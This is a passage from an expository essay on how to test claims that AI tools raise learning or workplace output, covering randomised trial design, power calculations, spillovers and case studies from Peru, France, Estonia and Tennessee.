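(5 × 10% − 3 × 10%) / 8 = +2.5%

Plants without AI close too, so the bias depends on how much more often adopters fail.

The early losses also seem to be mostly real. McElheran and colleagues found that inventories of unfinished goods rose, and that older plants gave up management practices that had been working well. Losing those practices explains about half of the older plants' loss. A firm can expect a later return on training, but dropping a useful practice may just leave it worse off. The data end in 2022, so they mostly concern systems for tasks such as prediction and quality control, not chatbots.

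Evidence from large companies is less clear. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a J-curve in profit margins, a fall followed by a rise, outside the technology sector but no clear one within it. The paper acknowledges that firms expecting the largest benefit may adopt AI most aggressively. If so, part of the later rise comes from which firms adopted AI rather than from AI itself.

### What would count against delay

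Delay can explain any failure unless someone sets a date by which gains should appear. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* claims that the return on AI spending "is there, but delayed". Its model puts the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and the benefits at 24 to 42 months. The model assumes a J-curve, so these dates aren't evidence for one, but they do make the claim testable. A firm that adopted AI in January 2023 and had gained nothing by the end of 2026 would count against it. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* is more careful, and warns against assuming that weak early performance means gains will follow. David also thought that gains from a new technology were not assured, because firms can spend heavily on approaches that don't work.

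Electricity is also a flattering comparison, because people remember it as a success. Educational television had decades to show results too. In 1964 the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped it would help poor countries transform their schools and farms. Nearly half a century later, Toyama judged that its effect fell far short of even Schramm's cautious expectations.

If the delay argument is right, later groups of pupils should do better as their teachers learn to use the technology. Cueto and colleagues found no such trend over eight years in Peru's laptop schools, which is strong evidence that time alone was not enough. A defender can reasonably answer that the schools never made the necessary changes, since many teachers got no training. But that answer supports training and reorganisation, not a government plan that relies only on waiting.

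Peru's school internet program, where gains grew as schools hired teachers with computer training, is much better evidence that gains can be delayed. In household surveys that Kho and colleagues used, pupils' reported internet use was 50 percent higher after five years. But scores had already risen slightly in the first year, so the schools did not go from failure to success. They also had a head start, since a school officially needed electricity and a computer lab secured against theft to qualify, and larger schools had priority.

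The two Peruvian programs suggest checking, while waiting for gains, whether teachers are being trained and lessons are changing. If both are happening and results still don't improve from one year to the next, delay becomes a poor explanation. If neither is happening, flat results are weaker evidence about what the technology could do, but there is also little reason to expect them to improve. Firms adopting AI may need less time than factories did with electricity, since they don't have to rebuild the plant. One software company reorganised its code review within a year.

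### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that AI can do the task itself, which makes past failures a worse guide to both its benefits and its harms. A laptop without AI can't write a history essay or answer a customer, so the failure of laptops to raise test scores doesn't limit what AI could achieve. Peru's pupils lost little because they mostly ignored the laptops in class, but a pupil who uses AI every day to avoid thinking could lose a good deal.

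At work, the same ability can be valuable even if nobody learns anything. Most of the laptop evidence is about learning, so it is a poor basis for predicting whether a support centre will resolve more cases. It is still useful for checking the steps after the task, because a firm can lose a gain when work waits in a review queue, just as a school can lose one by leaving laptops in a cupboard.

AI also improves while researchers are studying it. Peru's laptops aged and broke during the long study, but an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight. If a tutor had no effect in the first year of a trial and raised scores by 0.10 SD in the second, the average would be 0.05 SD, which is not the effect of either version. Such changes make AI harder to test and make old results a worse guide to what it can do. They make evidence about usage much less outdated, since a better tutor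 still cannot help a pupil who never opens it.

Many people choose AI for themselves, whereas governments usually chose the laptops. Low use in Peru is therefore a poor guide to how much programmers will use a subscription they buy themselves, but a university that gives everyone an assistant may also see low use, as Maryland did. For researchers, choice mainly makes testing harder, because people who adopt a tool differ from people who don't.

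The laptop record is more relevant in poor areas because most AI tutors need a reliable internet connection, while Peru's laptops worked offline. Olsen and Thomas note that only about 40 percent of the world's primary schools had internet access in 2022, so many schools could be unable to use AI tutors at all.

AI is harder to test when it spreads into comparison groups. This is an old problem, but it happens faster with AI. Peru's comparison schools had to wait years for the government to send them laptops, while a student in a comparison class can open a free chatbot in a minute. If both groups use AI, a trial may find no difference between them even if AI has helped or harmed everyone.

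Benefits can also spread to people who don't use the tool. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40 percent higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the same method gave an implausibly large 44 percent loss for some adopters, which the researchers do not regard as typical. But if the effect is real, comparing plants within such a firm could make AI look harmful even if the whole firm had gained.

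## How to test a claim that AI raises learning or output

A fair test of an AI tool depends mostly on decisions that a school or firm makes before anyone gets the tool. There are six steps:

1. Write down the claim, the final outcome it concerns and the smallest gain that would justify the cost.
2. Choose a comparison condition that matches the decision.
3. Draw lots for who gets the tool, among pupils, schools or teams, depending on where the gain should appear.
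4. Record who uses the tool, how much, and which version.
5. Measure the final outcome, after a delay if the claim is about learning.
6. Publish the effect of the offer first, whatever it turns out to be.

### Writing down the claim

"AI will transform maths lessons" is too vague to test. A testable version is that seventh graders who have an AI tutor in two practice sessions a week from September will score at least 0.06 SD higher in maths in May than seventh graders who use the same software without the tutor. If they score only 0.01 SD higher, everyone can agree that the gain was smaller than claimed.

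The smallest worthwhile gain depends on the price and on what else the money could buy. Suppose the tutor costs $30 per pupil per year, including training and staff time. The district could instead pay for extra supervised practice, which raises scores by 0.02 SD for every $10. The tutor is then worth buying only if it raises scores by at least:

(30 / 10) × 0.02 = 0.06 SD

A gain of 0.02 SD could be real, and statistically significant in a large enough trial, but still a poor use of $30.

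Student satisfaction is quick to measure but can be a poor guide to learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, about 16 times as many students said the AI had improved their course as said it had made the course worse, yet official course ratings were no higher with AI than without it. Exam scores rose, so a university that relied on the ratings would have missed the gain.

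The test plan should go on a public registry, with a date, before any results arrive. Otherwise a company that measures ten outcomes can see which one improved and then call that the goal.

### A school trial with three groups

Take a ministry that is considering maths software with an AI tutor. It draws lots to put schools into three groups. One continues with usual teaching, one gets the practice software, and one gets the same software with the tutor switched on. Each comparison answers a different question:

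| Comparison | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software against usual teaching | Is the software better than the lessons it replaces? | A school deciding whether to buy software at all |
| Software with tutor against software alone | Does the tutor add anything? | A school that already has the software |
| Software with tutor against usual teaching | Is the whole package better than the lessons it replaces? | A school deciding whether to buy both |

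If the software alone raises scores by 0.05 SD and the software with the tutor raises them by 0.08 SD, the company can truthfully advertise 0.08 SD, but a school that already has the software should expect only 0.03 SD from adding the tutor.

These comparisons are fair only if the groups are alike in other ways. All three should spend the same two sessions a week on maths, and both software groups should have the same devices, training and supervision. If only the tutor group has a supervisor, any gain from the supervision will be counted as an effect of the tutor.

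France has run a large trial with a similar structure. *The effect of AI-enhanced instruction on students' learning* (Azmat and Lobut, 2025) describes a lottery that assigned about 300 high schools to different versions of MIA Seconde, the education ministry's app for French and maths. In the comparison schools, teachers choose exercises from the app's library. A second group has the same library plus an AI module that chooses exercises to suit each student. A third group also has a tool that pairs students to check each other's answers. The AI is an adaptive program, closer to Mindspark than to a chatbot.

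Giving every school the app should discourage the comparison schools from dropping out. It also means any gain from the AI module is unlikely to come from extra time on maths or French. But the trial has no group of schools on usual teaching, so it cannot show whether the app itself is worth having.

A trial can easily remove too much from its comparison group. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) describes a planned trial comparing learning software with and without AI. The comparison group would have neither the AI feedback nor the feature that adapts the order of exercises, although software could adapt the order without a language model. A gain could therefore come from either feature.

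Some researchers prefer to compare students who use AI with students who have neither AI nor a substitute for it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveyed experiments on learning and excluded any that compared AI with alternatives such as human tutoring or structured hints. That is a sensible rule for estimating the effect of access to AI alone, but a school that can already offer structured hints needs to know whether AI works better than those hints.

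All three groups should take the final test without AI. If the tutor stayed on during the test, only the third group would have its help. If every group had the tutor, a good one could bring them all close to full marks and hide what they had learned. A second test with AI for everyone would be useful if the ministry also wants to know whether pupils have learned to work well with it.

The main test could come at the end of the school year, with another after the summer holidays to see what pupils remember. Some people will drop out before a delayed test. Only 85 of the 120 students randomly assigned in Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* took the surprise test 45 days later. Schools can usually keep more pupils in the study by testing during an ordinary lesson.

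### How many schools

The number of schools limits how small a gain a trial can find. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √{[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / (0.25 J)}

J is the total number of schools, m is the number of pupils tested in each, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. The 0.25 comes from splitting the schools in half (0.5 × 0.5). The 2.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

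With 40 schools, 60 pupils in each and a ρ of 0.10, the result is:

2.8 × √{[0.10 + 0.90/60] / (0.25 × 40)} ≈ 0.30 SD

That is poor for a trial with 2,400 pupils. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each extra pupil there adds less information than a pupil from a new school would. In this example, the 2,400 pupils provide about as much information as 350 unrelated pupils would. Testing twice as many pupils in each school would lower the smallest detectable effect only to 0.29 SD, whereas doubling the number of schools would lower it to 0.21 SD.

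Earlier test scores help much more, and they are often free. If they explain 70 percent of the variation both between schools and within them, only 30 percent is left to obscure the effect:

0.30 × √0.30 ≈ 0.16 SD

Even then, 40 schools are too few to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the size that would justify the cost. Detecting it takes about 300 schools, because halving the detectable effect requires four times as many schools. The three-group trial would need about 450, or 150 in each group, to detect a difference of 0.06 SD between any two groups.

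A lottery among pupils can be far more efficient when the only question is whether the tutor adds anything. In the same 40 schools, the software could switch the tutor on for half the pupils in each class. Differences between schools would then largely cancel out, and the trial could detect:

2.8 × √{(0.90 × 0.30) / (0.25 × 2,400)} ≈ 0.06 SD

This assumes that the tutor works about equally well in every school and that pupils don't share it. It would also miss any benefit from teachers reorganising lessons around the tutor, since both halves of the class would have the same lessons. If the gain is expected to come from reorganised lessons, the ministry has to draw lots among classes or schools.

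The smallest effect a trial can detect is only an estimate at the planning stage. For the Tennessee experiment, *AI-Powered Tutoring* assumed 66 grade groups with about 50 pupils in each and a ρ of 0.1, and reported a smallest detectable effect of 0.17 SD. The formula gives 0.24 SD for those numbers, or 0.17 SD if earlier scores explain about another half of the variation. The finished trial was more precise than planned. Its margin of error over two years was about ±0.07 SD, which corresponds to a detectable effect of about 0.10 SD, still larger than the estimated effect of 0.06 SD.

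Even with 300 schools, the French researchers expect to detect effects no smaller than 0.18 SD. Each comparison uses only two of the three groups, and French high schools may differ widely, since the trial includes both general and vocational ones. If the AI module adds 0.06 SD, the trial will probably miss it.

Testing several products at once also makes it harder to detect the effect of each one. Biehl (2026), in *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning*, registered a trial in 400 schools in the Dominican Republic, with three AI platforms and a comparison group that teaches as usual. The trial should be able to detect an average effect of the three platforms as small as 0.13 SD. Given the planned numbers of teachers, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.16 SD between any one platform and usual teaching, and about 0.17 SD between two platforms. The ministry is therefore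 more likely to learn whether such platforms help on average than which one to buy.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the 40-school trial, after adjusting for earlier scores, finds a gain of 0.03 SD that is not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.15 SD. That result rules out a large benefit, but the tutor could still be doing some harm or producing twice the gain that would justify its cost.

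If the tutor's true effect were 0.06 SD, about five in six trials of this size would show no significant effect. Most of the rest would overestimate the effect by a factor of about two or more, because an estimate has to reach about 0.12 SD to be significant.

Eedi, which sells maths software, calls a one-year trial of this kind a "null result". The estimate was 0.10 SD, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.24. A school can check whether a trial rules out a worthwhile gain by comparing the top of the interval with the smallest gain it would pay for. Here the top is well above most plausible values for that minimum, so the trial doesn't rule out gains of that size.

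Eedi's figures from a second, two-year trial show why the effect of the offer should come first. The company reports gains of 0.48 SD for pupils who answered at least 240 questions and 0.84 SD for those who answered at least 400. About 60 percent and 39 percent of pupils reached those thresholds. Multiplying each gain by its take-up gives:

0.48 × 0.60 ≈ 0.29 SD

0.84 × 0.39 ≈ 0.33 SD

Both figures imply an average gain of roughly 0.3 SD for everyone offered the software, which is still impressive. The 0.84 looks much larger mainly because the threshold is higher.

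*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) takes a better approach. It reports a trial with more than 300 college students and includes everyone offered ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems, even those who used it little. Their microeconomics scores were about 15 percent higher than those of students who used ordinary online resources. The trial found no distinguishable difference in neuroscience scores, and publishing that result too makes the microeconomics gain more believable.

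### A workplace rollout in random order

A firm can rarely withhold a promising tool from half its staff for a year, but it often has to introduce the tool in stages anyway. Take a software company with 24 teams that plans to give them a coding agent over nine months. It draws lots for the order:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 teams | No agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
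| Next 8 teams | No agent | No agent | Agent | Agent |
| Last 8 teams | No agent | No agent | No agent | Agent |

The fair comparison is between teams with and without the agent in the same quarter. Comparing October with January would mix the agent's effect with everything else that changed during the year. By October every team has the agent, so any fair comparison has to come from the two middle quarters.

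Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* used a simple version with two starting dates, randomly assigning classes to introduce AI either immediately or a term later.

The company should judge teams on finished output, such as features that customers can use, and count rework too. Suppose a team used to finish 20 features a quarter and spend two features' worth of effort on repairs. With the agent, it finishes 23 but spends four features' worth of effort on repairs. Its output rises by 15 percent before subtracting repairs, but only from 18 to 19 features, or about 6 percent, after subtracting them. Faults can take months to appear, so the company should track each feature for the same length of time after release. Someone who doesn't know which teams have the agent should judge the size and quality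 of the features.

Even a company with 24 teams can detect only fairly large gains. If a team's quarterly output typically varies by 30 percent around the average, splitting the teams in half for one quarter gives a smallest detectable effect of:

2.8 × 30% / √(0.25 × 24) ≈ 34%

If each team's earlier output explains 80 percent of that variation, the figure falls to about 15 percent. The random-order design should do about as well or slightly better, since it provides two quarters of comparisons. A 5 percent gain could be worth many times what the agent costs and still go undetected. A company in this position should report the whole interval and, if it can, combine its results with those of similar firms.

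### Spillovers and refusals at work

Sharing reviewers can distort a comparison between teams with and without the agent. Suppose teams with the agent finish 10 percent more work than before, but their extra code fills the review queue, so teams without it finish 5 percent less. The measured gap is about 16 percent (1.10/0.95). If half the teams have the agent, the company's total output has risen by only 2.5 percent.

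The company could avoid this by drawing lots among departments that have their own reviewers. The estimate would be less precise because there would be fewer units to compare, but it would answer the right question. The company could also record how long each team's work waits for review, to see whether the queue is growing.

Spillovers can also make a tool look worse than it is. Staff who are still waiting may learn useful tricks from colleagues or pay for an AI account themselves. The company should ask about private accounts before and during the rollout. If most of the waiting teams already use AI, the trial compares the official agent with whatever staff had found for themselves. That may be what the company needs to know before it buys licences, but it doesn't measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

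Refusal is a smaller problem when the tool is new to everyone, because nobody has to give up something they rely on. It was a problem in METR's second trial because programmers were already used to AI. Where workers already use AI, the company could compare the new agent with the current one instead of with no AI. It should also record who refuses before the draw, and count anyone who refuses afterwards in their assigned group. Removing people who dislike the agent would bias the results in its favor.

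Waiting teams might also put off work that suits AI until their turn comes. They would then finish less while waiting and more once they have the agent, and the company would mistake the effect of the delay for a gain from AI. The company can reduce this problem by setting each quarter's list of projects before drawing lots, much as METR's first trial did with its tasks.

### Testing a tool that keeps changing

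*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of short randomised trials to keep up with new models. Researchers use the first trial to look for a sign that the tool works, and later ones to check whether the result holds for other pupils and newer versions. They then combine the trials' results.

One test of the approach used Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that pupils in England take at about 16. A lottery gave some pupils four weekly half-hour activities on Medly, while the others spent the same time revising the topic with materials of their choice. Pupils offered Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the final test than the others (interval 0.18 to 0.48).

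That is a large effect for two hours of work, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31 percent did not take the last one, and the comparison group lost a larger share. The test had only five questions, closely matched to the syllabus. An AI marked the answers, and class teachers, who probably knew which pupils had used Medly, could change the marks. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary. A useful second trial would have outside markers, a later test and fewer missing pupils.

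Averaging four trials of that size would cut the margin of error from about ±0.15 to ±0.08 SD if they all measured the same effect. If Medly changed between trials, the average would not apply to any single version, though a steady gain across versions would be more reassuring than one good result. The series must also include every trial, because a company that runs ten trials of a useless tutor has about a 22 percent chance of finding a significant gain in at least one (1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). Registering the whole series in advance makes it harder to publish only the favorable results.

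In every trial, researchers should record the model, the date of each update, the instructions the company gave the model, and how pupils or staff used it. When an update arrives during a trial, the best response is to randomize the users again and give half of them the new version for a few weeks. Khan Academy missed that chance in Tennessee when it gave every pupil the new Khanmigo window at once.

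Giving each version of an AI tool the same set of tasks is a cheap way to tell whether an update matters. A school could keep 200 typical pupil mistakes and have teachers grade how each new version of the tutor responds. A support company could do the same with old customer cases. If the new version responds much like the old one, the earlier trial is still a reasonable guide. If it is far better, or starts giving away answers, the school needs a new trial. The tasks should stay private, or AI companies could train their models on them. The tasks test only the tutor, so they can't show whether pupils will use it.

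A way of using AI usually lasts longer than any one AI product. The trial across 19 universities tested a policy of letting instructors design their own AI tools with technical support. The instructors created 33 kinds, from practice tutors to simulated business negotiations. A university could follow the same policy with next year's models. But because the tools varied so much, nobody knows which kinds worked, and the researchers say their trial was too small to tell.

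The app in France's trial may well look old by the time the results arrive, but it will still be worth knowing whether software chooses exercises better than teachers do. The ministry announced the app in December 2023. By October 2024, as the trial was getting under way, Le Monde was already asking in *MIA Seconde* (2024) whether ChatGPT had made it obsolete. The results were not due until 2026, according to Académie de Martinique's *Evaluation MIA Seconde* (2024).

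### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap has one of the most ambitious evaluation plans of any national program. The program began in 2025 by giving upper secondary teachers premium AI accounts. In late January 2026, students in grades 10 and 11 got their own app based on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, an article written with AI assistance, the app tends to ask questions before it helps, and the program keeps testing it against 19 criteria for good tutoring.

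In October 2025 the program's head, Ivo Visak, said the program would measure its effects with usage statistics and user feedback in the short term, and with studies by Estonian universities in the long term (Visak, 2025). This division is sensible as long as nobody treats the early figures as evidence of learning.

The program has been open about those early figures. Slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), as the program is called in Estonian, set results for May 2026 beside their targets:

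| Measure for students | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an account | 62.4% | 80% |
| Used the app that month | 45.9% | 60% |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.07 | 4.2 |

The 45.9 percent figure covers only students who had opened an account. Of the 19,674 students invited, 5,705 (29 percent) used the app that month. The satisfaction score comes from only 182 students, some of whom complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. None of the targets in the slides is for learning.

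The evidence on learning will come from a randomised trial of more than 9,000 students by the University of Tartu, with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial will use standardised tests as well as students' chats. OpenAI supplies the technology behind the app, so it matters that the universities control the analysis and publish whatever they find.

OpenAI is developing measures with both universities, including automatic ratings of how well a conversation supported learning and how persistent a student was. These measures could explain why the app works or doesn't, but chats alone could not show whether it works. Students who never open the app leave no chats, so a comparison with them needs a test that everyone takes.

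Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI explains what the trial assigns by lottery. Apolitical describes a program that covered every upper secondary school from the start, so after January there was no obvious group of students without access. Between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students were already using commercial AI for schoolwork. A trial could still, for instance, compare two versions of the app or encourage some students to use it more.

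When a school cannot withhold a tool, a good option is to encourage a randomly chosen group of students to use it. In *Teaching Econometrics with AI*, Gallegos (2025) planned to email a randomly chosen group of university students, urging them to use a course chatbot that their classmates could use too. The drawback is that the difference between the groups will be small. If encouragement raises regular use by 15 percentage points, and regular use raises scores by 0.20 SD, the groups' average scores will differ by only 0.03 SD.

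A trial with 9,000 students and good data on their earlier scores could barely detect an effect that small if it randomly assigned individual students. If it instead randomly assigned 150 schools of 60 students each, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.08 standard deviations.

The timetable is a bigger weakness. TI-Hüpe planned to publish interim results in 2026–27, while extending the program to 38,000 more students in new tenth grades and vocational schools. The full results of the impact study are due the following year, so Estonia will have made its main decision to expand before it has its best evidence. Choosing by lottery which vocational schools join first would at least make the expansion a second trial.

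### Stanford's framework for schools

In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Stanford researchers Barnard, Fesler and Loeb argue that products change too quickly for schools to rely only on studies of each one. They suggest that schools judge an untested tool by whether it gives students more of the experiences that research has already linked to learning: personalised instruction, complex problem-solving, collaborative projects, substantive discussion and lasting relationships with teachers.

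This is a good way to decide what to try. It would lead a school to prefer a chatbot that gives teachers more time for discussion over one that writes essays. It also applies to tools for teachers, where Barnard and colleagues say the benefit depends on what teachers do with the time they save.

The framework would have failed as a substitute for a trial in Tennessee, though. Khanmigo offered every pupil personalised help, but most rarely asked for it. A school using the framework should therefore measure how often pupils have the intended experience, not just whether the tool offers it. Even then, a conversation that looks like good tutoring may teach less than an ordinary exercise. The researchers' priorities for future studies include testing pupils without the tool and following them for longer, which would reveal both problems.

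### Are trials too slow and expensive?

Researchers can run randomised trials of AI while the technology is changing, though many administrators think it moves too fast for them. In the Medly trial, pupils had the tutor for four weeks, and Ghahramani reports results from Sierra Leone after eight weeks. By December 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, an online list of randomised trials related to AI in education, had 172 entries, though some concern outcomes other than learning or output, such as mental health.

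The objection is stronger for effects that take years. A short trial of Peru's school internet would have missed most of the gain. No four-week study can show whether pupils who grow up with AI tutors will be better or worse at maths at 18. A ministry can start small trials now and follow the same pupils through school records, as researchers did in Peru, but it will have to make some decisions before it has the results.

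A trial's cost depends mainly on whether it needs its own tests and staff. A ministry that is already introducing a tool in stages, and already tests every pupil, needs little more than a lottery and someone to analyse the results. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD requires 300 schools, more than most districts can enlist, but several districts could pool their results, and some questions can be answered with a lottery among pupils instead of schools.

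A single school should usually not run its own trial. Licences for 500 pupils at $15 each would cost $7,500 a year, less than a careful evaluation, and the school would have too few pupils to detect a modest gain. It would do better to look for an existing trial with similar pupils and a similar comparison condition, then check after a month whether its own pupils are using the tool. A government about to buy licences for a million pupils at the same price would spend $15 million a year, and could easily justify spending a few percent of that on a trial first.
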